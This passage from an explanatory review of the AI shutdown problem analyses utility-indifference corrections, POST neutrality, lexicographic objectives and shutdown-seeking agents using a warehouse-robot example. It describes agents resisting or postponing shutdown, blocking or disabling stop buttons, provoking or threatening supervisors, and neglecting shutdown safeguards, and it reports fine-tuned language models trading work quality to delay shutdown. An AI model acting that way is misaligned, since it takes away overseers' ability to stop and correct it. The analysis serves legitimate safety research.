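LeCun's critic, which learns to estimate later costs from the current state, could supply $V_N$ with much less computation. But it learns from past runs, including those that ended in shutdown. If supervisors stopped the robot in a fifth of its earlier jobs, the critic would learn that the average cost of a job is 2, although the cost of an uninterrupted job is 0. Designers would have to train a separate critic on uninterrupted runs.

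### Errors in the estimate

The planner now has two predictions of the same uninterrupted future, one from its main search and one inside the compensation. Both can be wrong about the world without doing any harm to the balance, provided they agree. Suppose instead that the compensation overstates the cost of carrying on by $\varepsilon$. If the probability of a press is $p$, the expected cost of a plan is

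$$(1-p)\,V_N + p\,(V_N + \varepsilon) = V_N + p\,\varepsilon$$

Reducing $p$ by 0.1 therefore saves $0.1\,\varepsilon$. A positive error gives the agent an incentive to prevent shutdown, and a negative error gives it an incentive to provoke shutdown, in proportion to the size of the error. A quick inner search will often miss the best way to continue, so it will tend to overstate $V_N$ and give the agent an incentive to prevent shutdown.

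Because interfering takes effort, small errors don't make the robot interfere. The warehouse robot blocks the aisle only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 2.5 and swerves only if it is below −0.625, the same margins as for a fixed credit. The critic's error of 2 would be just small enough to avoid blocking, but for a job worth 20 the same critic would be off by 4, and the robot would block. If interfering takes no effort, any error is enough to make the robot interfere. Thorstad restates a theorem of Thornley's that, under six assumptions, an agent reliably prevents a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and reliably causes a press if it prefers the outcome with one.

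*Absolutist AI* (2023) describes balancing this indifference as nearly impossible. That seems too pessimistic for small jobs and shutdown buttons that are awkward to reach, but it overlooks that planners make the problem worse, because the error in the estimate differs from state to state and a planner chooses which states to head for. Suppose the robot could get itself stopped in 100 different situations, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 100 errors is typically about −2.5. A planner that compares all 100 situations will find that one. Swerving to reach it adds 0.5, so the planner predicts a total cost about 2 lower than for an ordinary delivery. Designers who tested the estimate only on randomly chosen states would find it unbiased and miss this problem.

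*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) warns more generally that a powerful agent with an imperfect world model has an incentive to find and exploit the noise in its weakest predictions, so it needs to lower the value it assigns to outcomes it is unsure about. In a compensated planner, this adjustment would have to affect the futures with and without a shutdown equally, or their values would become unbalanced again.

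### Managing the news

Even with perfect estimates, the formula of Soares and colleagues has a flaw. Before the button is pressed, the agent maximizes its average utility over only the cases in which nobody presses it, so the agent can raise this average by making sure that somebody presses it in the bad cases.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a tiny arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average utility over the unpressed cases is 10, and the agent builds the arm. This works however unlikely the good outcome is, so the agent will also take gambles it is very likely to lose.

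A robot that can't reach its own button would have to do something worse to get itself stopped. Suppose the loading dock is locked half the time and the robot can't finish its job when the dock is locked, so its expected cost is 5. If it commits to ramming the shelves whenever it finds the dock locked, the supervisor will stop it in exactly those cases. The dock is open in all the remaining cases, so the formula gives a cost of 0.

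The incentive also works in the other direction, giving the agent a reason to change people who tend to shut it down just after something it rates as very good news. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which critics say recommends actions that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. They suggest that reasoning about causes might repair the formula.

### A button that nobody looks after

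The compensation cancels any loss from shutdown, however large, so the agent has no reason to make sure that a shutdown would go well.

Suppose the robot is writing software for a forklift that will help with the job. Adding a stop function takes effort worth 0.01. Without one, the forklift would keep driving after a stop request, which would add 1,000 to the shutdown cost.

| | Cost if nobody presses | Cost if somebody presses |
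|---|---|---|
| Forklift with a stop function | 0.01 | 0.01 + 10 + 0 − 10 = 0.01 |
| Forklift without one | 0 | 1,010 + 0 − 1,010 = 0 |

The robot leaves the stop function out. Soares and colleagues prove that it does so no matter how little this saves or how much damage it causes. The robot also won't tighten a loose wire in its own stop button, since doing so takes effort and gains it nothing. Armstrong adds that an indifferent AI may dismantle the button if it needs the raw materials.

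Carey makes a similar point about a version that sets the compensation once the agent has reached a state in which people can stop it. The agent accepts shutdown if avoiding that state would be slightly worse for its objective, but avoids the state if doing so brings a slight benefit, for example because the button's parts are useful elsewhere. Carey adds that exact indifference often leaves the agent's choice undefined. Telling the agent to break ties by asking a human would make it ask whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

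*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which utility indifference does produce an agent that follows shutdown instructions. Among other things, the human has to remain vigilant, and the agent has to remain able to obey, no matter what it did earlier. The forklift example violates the second condition, and the compensation gives the robot no incentive to stay able to obey.

This failure is hard to remove because the formula was supposed to make the agent pursue only its normal utility until somebody presses the button, and an agent that spends time on its stop button departs from that. Soares and colleagues don't know how much time it should spend. If it had to put preserving its shutdown behavior above everything else, it might waste resources checking the button repeatedly.

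### Planning for a press that never comes

Until someone presses the shutdown button, a compensated agent makes the same choices as an uncompensated agent that is certain nobody will press it. Suppose a supervisor switches a compensated robot off every day at noon. Rearranging the shelves in the morning takes 1 unit of effort and would save 2 units in the afternoon. The robot rearranges them every morning, even though it is always off by the time the work would help.

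That is only wasteful, but the same reasoning could be dangerous. At five to twelve, the robot might start moving a heavy load that is safe before and after the move but not during it. The prospect of leaving the load half moved wouldn't affect the robot's decision, because the compensation cancels the loss.

Armstrong accepts this as a consequence of indifference. An indifferent agent will give up anything it may value after a change for a tiny gain beforehand, which he calls "a feature of the setup, not a bug", though perhaps an undesirable one. If the compensated planner behaves as though no press will come, designers could avoid the second optimization by leaving presses out of its search altogether, as Holtman later did in a design called counterfactual planning.

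### Causal versions of the correction

In Armstrong's own version of the method, the stop signal travels along a wire and passes through a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that almost always lets it through. The compensation is instead based on a comparison of two worlds with the same history up to that event, one where the signal gets through and one where it doesn't. If the dock is locked, it is locked in both worlds. Being stopped then leaves the robot with the same cost of 10 that the locked dock would have brought anyway, so it gains nothing by ramming the shelves.

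The signal must have some chance of failing. If the AI works out that this chance is zero, the correction requires it to divide zero by zero. Holtman found a similar problem in the formula of Soares and colleagues, which has no cases without a press to average over when the agent is certain that a press is coming. The warehouse robot would face this problem whenever it swerved in front of a supervisor who was sure to react. Holtman's simulator used zero for the missing average, and the simulated agent went back to delaying the press.

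Armstrong's correction also covers only the signal on that wire. The robot behaves as though the signal will always fail, so it may still have a reason to keep the supervisor away from the power cable.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes five related methods. In its example, a robot hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later earns a reward for serving drinks to people who wear them. The robot gives everyone a wristband because the expected reward is 0.99, compared with about 0.5 for judging people's ages as well as it can. One remedy is to base the reward for a drink on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID, since the robot's actual choices can't change that.

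Designers could treat a stop button in the same way, by making the robot's penalty depend on whether the supervisor would have pressed the button if the robot had followed some default behavior. The robot would then gain nothing by blocking the aisle. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this method isn't useful when people want control in the actual world. If the robot does something dangerous that the default behavior would have avoided, the supervisor's actual press doesn't affect the penalty.

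In another of their methods, the robot's reward still depends on real events, but only on rare cases that it can't influence, such as the 1% of customers whose ID a human checks at random. For a stop button, these cases could be a few presses that happen whatever the robot does. If the robot can't tell these from ordinary presses, it has to respond properly to all presses. The designers then have to make sure that the robot can neither influence nor recognize those few.

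*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes a more direct method. Designers choose a part of the world that the agent should not try to control, and train the agent to count only the effects of its actions that don't pass through that part. If the warehouse robot had to ignore its effect on the supervisor's decision, it would keep the probability of a press at 0.2 in every calculation. It would then calculate a loss of 2 for leaving the button alone and 2.5 for blocking or swerving.

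This robot needs no compensation, and it doesn't plan as though the press will never come. It would also give the forklift a stop function, because a 20% chance of adding 1,000 to the cost outweighs an effort of 0.01. But it needs a causal model that separates its influence on the supervisor from all its other effects. The designers also have to choose the protected part carefully, because if they protect only the supervisor's decision, the robot could still gain by cutting the wire behind the button.

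### Whether the agent would keep its correction

All these compensatory rewards have the same form, according to *Indifference and compensatory rewards*. The agent receives the value it expected under its old reward and behavior, minus the value it expects under the new ones. Some learning algorithms estimate the value of the best behavior regardless of how the agent is currently behaving. For these algorithms the difference is zero, so people can interrupt them without adding a compensatory reward.

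When the payment isn't zero, it can be unstable. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would expect neither gain nor loss from deleting its correction. A reader of *All the indifference designs*, Armstrong's list of these proposals, asks which of them an AI would keep if it could remove them by pressing a button.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new behavior, which gives the agent a small stake in what happens after the change. Holtman similarly scaled the whole correction down to 90%. The simulated agent then avoided building machinery that nobody could stop, but it regained a weak incentive to influence when people would press the button.

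### Holtman's car factory

Holtman's agent runs a simulated car factory for 25 time steps. Each petrol car earns it 2 until people press a button to end petrol car production, and −2 afterward. Each electric car always earns it 1. People press the button after the sixth step unless the agent lobbies them to press it earlier or later. While it lobbies, the agent makes a tenth fewer cars per step.

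Without a correction, the agent delayed the button press whenever it had any lobbying power. Holtman first tried to remove this incentive by adjusting the rewards by hand. In one set of runs, the agent stopped lobbying when the reward for an electric car after the press was exactly 2. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

Holtman then had the agent calculate the compensation at the moment of the press, looking forward from there, as in the planner's formula above. The agent stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power in the comparison, even where one step of lobbying could move the press by five steps.

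This version also deals with most of the news problem. Holtman offered the agent a gamble that would either double its output for one step or reduce it to nothing, with an arm that pressed the button after a loss. Under the formula of Soares and colleagues, the agent gambled even with a 30% chance of winning, but under Holtman's it gambled only when the chance was at least 50%, so it judged the bet on its odds alone. The agent may still cause a press by gambling and losing, but not because the press improves its score.

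To make the agent look after its shutdown equipment, Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 to its normal reward whenever a shutdown would go too badly. The penalty applies whether or not anyone presses the button, so the compensation doesn't cancel it. The agent now gave up one car to protect the equipment it would need to make electric cars after the button was pressed. It also chose a second assembly line with a stop function over one without. But it still had no reason to add a stop function to a line that made only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counted only finished cars.

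### What the proofs cover

Holtman proves that the agent follows its normal reward, including the new penalty, before the button press and its shutdown reward afterward. The proof assumes that the agent can always protect its reward function from changes, and that the rest of the world reacts the same way whichever reward function the agent has.

Whether the agent leaves the button alone depends on how the system is engineered. In the simulations, the agent left the button alone if disabling it reduced that step's output by 1%. If disabling it had no effect on output, the agent was indifferent, and if disabling it raised output by 1%, the agent either disabled the button or pressed it. Holtman therefore suggests replacing the button with a stream of signed messages that give the agent permission to continue. To disable this mechanism, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack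 the center that sends the messages.

The assumption that the agent will protect its reward function can also fail. An outsider could get the agent to delete its correction by offering it six extra cars. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, which raised the number of cars the outsider would have to offer to about 5,000. If the penalty is too high, the agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from giant meteorites, and anyone could extort cars from it by threatening to alter its reward function.

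Holtman calls one failure virtual self-sabotage. The compensation subtracts a predicted shutdown value, so the agent receives more when the prediction is lower. The agent calculates this value by imagining a copy of itself that has only the shutdown reward. If a device could detect which reward function an agent has, the agent could build one that ruins electric car production only for the imagined copy. The agent in the simulation built such a device when it could, then lobbied for an earlier button press to collect the extra compensation sooner. Holtman's improved correction prevents this by leaving the reward function unchanged in the imagined world.

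Holtman's simulated agent predicts its world perfectly, so the simulations don't test what happens when the two estimates of the uninterrupted future disagree. Holtman argues that the proofs also apply to agents that are still learning, provided their predictions are consistent enough with each other. A planner that saves time by using a critic for one estimate and a full search for the other might not meet that condition.

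### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a newer repair that doesn't need the predicted shutdown value. It lets the agent refuse a stop request at zero cost, so the agent gains nothing by working to block the button. It scores each action as though the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus if the agent accepts. With a bonus of 0.1, the warehouse robot's cost would be −0.1 if it left the button alone and accepted a stop, and 0.4 if it blocked the aisle. The agent receives this score as soon as it chooses an action and ignores later scores, so it has no reason to preserve its goal.

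The agent still has to predict an uninterrupted future for every action it considers, and it still chooses actions as though it will never be stopped. The design also gives it no reason to avoid preventing shutdown requests when doing so doesn't hinder its objective, so the people who install the button have to ensure that disrupting the button would hinder that objective at least slightly.

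## Ranking shutdown first, leaving it unranked, or making it the goal

The compensation term has to keep two predictions equal, so an error in either one can give the robot a reason to interfere with its stop button. Other researchers avoid this balancing by changing the form of the objective. They would rank obedience above the task, leave the agent with no preference about when it stops, or make its only goal either shutdown or staying under human control.

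### Obedience first, task last

Nayebi gives an agent five separate utilities. The agent plays a version of the off-switch game in which it can also send messages. The utilities have a fixed order of importance:

| Rank | Utility | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | Switch access | A loss for any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing |
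| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Caution | A loss for side effects, measured as the average change in a set of other quantities |
| 5 | Task | Ordinary usefulness, between $-B$ and $B$ |

The agent maximizes the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$. The weights fall from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ and must satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

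where $|c_{\min}|$ is the size of the smallest side effect the agent can have. If $B$ is 10, the task has a weight of 1 and the smallest side effect is 0.01, then weights of 3,013, 2,003, 2,002 and 2,001 for the four safety utilities are large enough.

Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy always waits for approval, keeps the off switch working, sends only true messages and avoids side effects. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. Errors in the utilities or the planning raise the chance of a violation in proportion to their size. The agent waits no matter how often the human errs or what each side knows, because it earns utility for the waiting itself. This avoids the problem that Garber and colleagues found, where an assistant acts without asking because it knows something the human doesn't.

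The drawback is that the agent asks before every action. A warehouse supervisor would have to approve every movement, unless designers let one approval cover a whole delivery. The supervisor also has to approve the right actions. Nayebi shows that an agent can meet the criteria for corrigibility and still do more harm than good. The proof that people benefit assumes a supervisor who stops every action they expect to be harmful.

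Nayebi's measures are better than a penalty for changing the probability of a stop request, which would discourage careful driving as well as blocking aisles. The switch-access utility depends on whether a stop command would work, and one suggested side-effect measure is whether anybody could shut the robot down within a few steps. A pallet in front of the button changes that, but careful driving doesn't. Neither measure discourages a robot from saving its risky work for the supervisor's lunch break, so preventing this depends entirely on the robot waiting for approval.

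A planner could compute this objective, since it is a weighted sum like LeCun's cost. But planners look many steps ahead, and Nayebi's guarantee for many rounds is much narrower than the one for a single round. It requires each safety margin, a quantity computed from the gaps between the weights, to exceed

$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{2\,B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the four safety weights and $B\alpha_5$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies utility for every step of delay. No choice of weights can make the smallest margin more than a fifth of $B_{\max}$, so the condition holds only if $\gamma$ is below 1/11. Such an agent gives an outcome three steps away less than a thousandth of the weight of an immediate one. LeCun's formula doesn't discount later costs at all, so the theorem doesn't cover his planner. This doesn't show that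 the planner would misbehave, but a planner that looks far ahead could accept one violation now for the sake of many small gains later.

The theorem also assumes that any agent the machine builds inherits the same five utilities. If somebody overwrites these utilities, the guarantees no longer apply. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide, for every altered agent, whether it will ever break the rules, although people can check its behavior over a limited number of steps.

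### Why a strict order is not a very large weight

Nayebi calls this ordering lexicographic, after the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A weighted sum can imitate such an order as long as the lower-priority terms stay small. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, explains why this eventually fails. A bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction has to exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying, and those gains add up if the robot has several tasks. In the warehouse, a penalty just above 10 is enough when a stop request interrupts one job, but the penalty has to be above 30 when the request interrupts three.

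An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every obedient plan would then have the same value and the robot couldn't rank a good delivery above a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore score obedience to the instruction and performance on the task separately, and use the task score only to break ties in obedience. This ranking violates the Archimedean property, under which enough small gains outweigh any large one.

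A strict order would be easy to build into a planner. The two-room planner described earlier repeatedly picks its lowest-cost candidate plans. Designers would make it sort the candidates by guardrail cost first and by task cost second.

The result depends on which guardrail is ranked first. If the penalty for working after a stop request is first, leaving the button alone and blocking the aisle both incur zero penalty. The planner then chooses by task cost and blocks the aisle, as it did with a hard constraint.

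Tiny risks can make this worse. Suppose the robot misses one button press in a million and keeps working. Leaving the button alone now carries a very small risk of disobedience, which the robot can eliminate by blocking the aisle completely. A planner with a strict order does so however much effort it takes, so the small risk has given it a new incentive to prevent presses. If the supervisor presses the button with probability 0.02, a planner with an ordinary weight of 1,000 on disobedience leaves the button alone, because the risk adds only 0.00002 to its expected penalty.

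Designers could instead rank access to the shutdown switch above everything else. But almost any movement has some minute chance of damaging the switch or its wiring, so the robot might never move. Benavoli and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a robot whose top rule is "do not kill", which refuses to drive to fetch a coffee because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think obeying a shutdown instruction is more manageable because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as an airline does by having a pilot aboard in case the autopilot goes off. Such preparation makes stopping safer, but it doesn't settle how a planner should treat a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking its own switch.

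Nayebi's conditions have the same problem, since the required weight $\alpha_4$ grows without limit as the smallest side effect shrinks. One of Nayebi's remedies is to ignore side effects below a threshold. This lets the robot work, but small permitted risks can accumulate. A robot that accepts a 0.1% chance of disabling its switch with each decision has a 63% chance of disabling it within 1,000 decisions. To limit the total risk, the threshold would have to apply to a whole shift or year rather than to each decision.

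Benavoli and colleagues also leave time out of their analysis. In their model, the human has already decided whether to give the shutdown instruction by the time the robot chooses, so the robot can't influence that decision. They point out that an agent might accept a loss now in order to manipulate its shutdown button later. Their result therefore supports strict priority as a way to make a machine stop when asked, but it is little evidence of how the machine would behave before the request.

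Some researchers consider three things necessary for safe AI, including a strict order and uncertainty about what people want. In 1,000 simulated assistance games, robots learned a person's utility from 30 imperfect choices. Robots that kept only a single best estimate never deferred to the person, while those that kept even a rough measure of their uncertainty sometimes did.

The third is allowing for incomplete preferences. People often can't rank two options, but developers who collect data to train language models usually make them pick one. Someone forced to choose may pick differently on different days, and a robot with no uncertainty will treat this inconsistency as error and stop deferring. Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that they can't compare the options.

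### No preference about when to stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

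Suppose the warehouse robot will shut down either at noon or at six. It prefers moving five crates by noon to moving three by noon. But it has no preference between five crates by noon and nine by six, or between three by noon and nine by six.

A single cost can't represent these preferences. If having no preference meant assigning equal costs, both noon outcomes would cost the same as nine crates by six, and therefore the same as each other, but the robot prefers five crates to three. If a robot were indifferent between noon and six, adding one crate to either side would give it a preference, whereas a robot with a POST agent's preferences would still have none.

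Critics of incomplete preferences worry that an agent could make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. The robot might swap five crates by noon for nine crates by six o'clock, then swap those for three crates by noon. It can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up, but a planner that starts afresh every cycle would need to keep a record of those options.

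Thornley proves that an agent satisfying POST and some other conditions maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. For the warehouse robot, suppose blocking the aisle still leaves a slight chance of a stop, and swerving at the shelves leaves a slight chance of carrying on. The costs are then as follows.

| Plan | Cost if somebody stops the robot | Cost if nobody does |
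|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 0 |
| Block the aisle | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Swerve at the shelves | 10.5 | 0.5 |

An ordinary planner blocks the aisle because this makes the outcomes in the first column unlikely. Thornley's agent compares plans only within each column, and it leaves the button alone because that gives a better result in both. It won't accept even a small loss to raise or lower the chance of a stop.

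One way to build this into a planner is to score each plan by

$$\sum_{\ell} q_\ell \;\mathbb{E}[\,C \mid \text{length } \ell;\ \text{plan}\,]$$

where $\ell$ is a possible trajectory length and designers choose the weights $q_\ell$ in advance. An ordinary planner would use the probabilities that the plan itself produces. With fixed weights of 0.2 for a stop and 0.8 for a full run, leaving the button alone scores 2 and blocking scores 2.5. This is still one number per plan, so the search can use it, but it is no longer the average of a cost assigned to outcomes. If a plan makes one of the lengths impossible, its term is undefined, and the planner needs another rule, such as picking a length at random and then finding the best plan of that length.

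A planner with this score does more to maintain its stop function than one with a compensation term. It would put a stop function in the forklift's software, because a forklift that kept driving would make the first column much worse.

The managing-the-news problem remains, though. In the earlier example, the loading dock is locked half the time. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected cost is 10 when stopped and 5 when not, so the plan scores 6. If it commits to ramming the shelves whenever it finds the dock locked, it goes unstopped only when the dock is open. Its expected cost when not stopped then falls to 0, and the plan scores about 2.1. The robot at least has no reason to use resources to hide such a scheme, so people would have a fair chance of noticing it.

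### Training agents to choose at random

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues introduced a reward for training agents to satisfy POST. They tested it on simple agents that store separate action probabilities for each situation. An agent collects coins in a small grid until it shuts down, and it can postpone the shutdown by stepping on a button.

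The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and the reward falls if it keeps choosing the same length. In round $i$ the reward is

$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $c$ is the value of the coins collected, $m$ is the most value the agent could have collected in a run of that length, $n$ is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose that length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two lengths, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long run in all four earlier rounds. The next reward is multiplied by 0.81 for another long run and by 1.23 for a short one. The agent does best by varying the length while collecting as much value as each length allows.

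Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to neural networks. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 for always choosing the same one. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose. In grids the agents hadn't seen in training, agents with the new reward scored about 0.75 on neutrality, and agents with a conventional reward scored 0. The new agents were also 11% or 17% more useful, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers hadn't expected this gain in usefulness and suspect that the randomness keeps agents from memorizing the training grids.

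They also fine-tuned language models. In October 2026 they reported that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier results, so they repeated these experiments with larger models and random ordering. The updated *Towards shutdownable agents* describes 2,048 training prompts, most of which let the model choose between an earlier and a later shutdown and between better and worse work. On 500 prompts about unfamiliar kinds of tasks, the four trained models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 for models trained on a conventional reward. The four models almost always chose the better work.

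A harder test, of a kind the training prompts never covered, measured whether the models would accept lower scores to postpone shutdown. In one prompt, a model summarizing a legal case has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend time on a script that reduces the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but its work then suffers and the scores fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent should decline it because the score is lower at either shutdown time. A second test used prompts where the expected gain was smaller. The table gives the share of answers that chose to postpone shutdown.

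| Model | Main test, conventional reward | Main test, new reward | Small gain, conventional reward | Small gain, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The new reward made every model less willing to give something up for a later shutdown, but each model still did so in 66% to 93% of its answers on the main test. The change doesn't seem to come only from the models answering more randomly. The trained models still influenced the shutdown time in at least 95% of answers when this improved their work and required giving nothing up, and they seldom did when it lowered the expected score. Random answering also couldn't push the share of answers that gave something up below 50%, yet two models fell below that level on the second test.

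These experiments test whether training can instill neutrality. Designers of a planner could write neutrality into the scoring rule, so these percentages don't apply to planners. Thornley intends POST as a safeguard for agents whose other goals have turned out wrong. Whether neutrality would be any more reliable than those goals in trained agents is an open question. Thornley expects that it would, because trainers can easily see how long an agent ran and reward it accurately.

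Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents much less useful. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the delay button, and the longer run offers more coins. A neutral agent picks each length half the time, and would do so even if the longer run offered a million times as much. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail, and who ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

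Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves this out. How much it matters depends on what counts as shutdown. A warehouse robot that was neutral about every way of stopping work wouldn't make a short trip to the charger just to keep going. If designers treat a flat battery as a delay in the job, and only a stop request as the end of a trajectory, the robot can plan its charging normally. It then gives up only the gains from avoiding its supervisor, as the designers intended.

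### Shutdown as the only goal

Goldstein and Robinson propose an agent whose only goal is to be switched off. People keep the switch out of the agent's reach and promise to use it once the agent has done some useful work. Such a planner is easy to write. It receives a penalty of 1 for every minute the robot is on and 0 after that. It has no incentive to stop a supervisor from pressing the button, because an earlier shutdown means a lower total penalty.

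It is difficult to get any work out of an agent whose goal is to be shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design of this kind, by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, as "suicidal", because the agent will shut itself down at once if it can. Goldstein and Robinson see an advantage in this, since a machine that becomes capable enough to reach its off switch will warn people by using it.

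This agent has, by design, an incentive to provoke its supervisor into switching it off. Suppose a delivery takes 20 minutes and the supervisor switches the robot off afterward. If swerving at the shelves gets it switched off after one minute, swerving reaches its goal 19 minutes sooner than delivering. The supervisor could remove the incentive by never stopping a robot that misbehaves, but people need the button to stop misbehaving robots.

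A robot that can talk might not need to damage anything to get switched off. It could instead threaten to drop a load on the walkway. Threatening takes the robot little effort if people give in, and it has a reason to make the threat believable. People can end the threat by switching the robot off, and it then can't make further demands. That makes it much less frightening than a machine that threatens people to stay on, and is probably the best reason to agree with Goldstein and Robinson that the danger is limited. But this assumes that people can safely switch the machine off. If it runs the ventilation in a mine, both the threat and the shutdown may put lives at risk.

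The robot's behavior also depends on what the cost counts. If it includes minutes after a restart, the robot gains by preventing anyone from switching it on again, so it might wreck its own hardware or lock people out of the building. A cost that stops counting at the first shutdown removes this incentive.

### Human control as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes an agent that still does useful work but has corrigibility as its only goal. He calls this approach Corrigibility as a Singular Target. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he describes an agent that obeys the people in charge in careful, low-impact ways, tells them about things that might be going wrong, and keeps them in control. It has no moral values. Earlier researchers mostly treated corrigibility as a limit on some other goal, such as curing cancer, and Harms thinks the other goal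 gives an agent reasons to work against the limit.

The warehouse example shows why this could help. So far, an unfinished job has cost the robot 10 whether or not the supervisor still wants it done. Suppose it costs 10 only while the supervisor still wants it done. Pressing the stop button withdraws the request, so stopping costs nothing. Leaving the button alone then has an expected cost of 0, while blocking the aisle costs 0.5.

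This simple cost is still not what Harms wants, because the robot could lower it by changing what the supervisor asks for. If a job takes effort worth 3 and persuading the supervisor to drop it takes effort worth 0.5, the robot will persuade the supervisor instead of doing the job. Designers would need to add a term for keeping the supervisor in control, and nobody has a formula for that. The idea is close to, and as vague as, "submission to humans", which LeCun names as a key guardrail.

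Harms would instead reward a model in training for behavior such as being willing to shut down or give up power. Designers of a planner could train a network to score plans for such behavior, but the search would then favor plans that exploit the network's errors, as Byrnes fears for LeCun's social terms. Without a competing task cost, the robot has less reason to escape control, but its measure of control could still be wrong.

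According to Wiblin, essentially nobody had tested the idea with training runs or benchmarks at the time of the interview. Harms himself calls the plan "extremely dangerous" and would prefer to slow down AI development. An agent without values of its own would also serve whoever controls it, including people who want to do harm.

### When causing a stop is the right thing to do

An agent that reports problems will sometimes cause its own shutdown. Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem counts it as a failure if an agent tries to cause its shutdown button to be pressed, but Thorstad's does not. Thorstad is concerned with agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and he thinks an urgent request to stop could give such an agent good reason to press its own button.

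An example supports him. Suppose the warehouse robot detects a loose wheel. If it keeps working, it has a 20% chance of causing an accident, for which its guardrails assign a penalty of 100, so the expected penalty is 20. Stopping prevents the accident but leaves the job undone, for a penalty of 10. If the robot doesn't report the wheel, the supervisor presses the button with probability 0.2, and the expected penalty is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 20 = 18$. If it does, that probability rises to 0.9 and the expected penalty falls to $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 20 = 11$. The robot therefore has a provocation incentive that most people would welcome.

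Thornley's neutral agent has no such incentive, because its cost is 10 if somebody stops it and 20 if nobody does, whether or not it reports the wheel. If reporting takes any effort, it won't report. Nayebi's truthfulness utility penalizes a false alarm but not silence. A robot whose only goal is shutdown would report the loose wheel, but it would also have a reason to loosen a wheel itself. Harms's agent is supposed to report the loose wheel because the supervisor would want to know.

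A robot is therefore at fault if it creates or invents a danger to get the supervisor to press the button, but not if it reports a danger that already exists, because the report leaves the supervisor better informed. A planner that penalized every increase in the probability of a stop would penalize honest warnings too. It would be better to penalize the damage and the deception directly, although designers would then face the earlier problem of listing the ways a robot can do harm.

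Bad provocation also remains relevant under Thorstad's narrower focus. A very capable agent that wanted to be switched off could threaten a catastrophe to make people request a stop. If they refused or didn't respond in time, its attempt could lead to the disaster that he wants shutdown to prevent.

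## Whether the planner foresees its shutdown, and how far ahead it plans

The warehouse robot blocks the aisle because its world model predicts that the supervisor will press the shutdown button, it plans as far ahead as the end of the job, and it can move a pallet. A planner that lacks any one of these abilities would not block the aisle to prevent a shutdown. Much of the disagreement over fixed objectives therefore depends on whether useful planners will have all three abilities, and whether designers can safely withhold one.

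### Learning where stops happen

A world model trained on logs that contain stops can learn, without any concept of a button, that the robot tends to end up motionless in certain places. The search will then favor plans that avoid those places.

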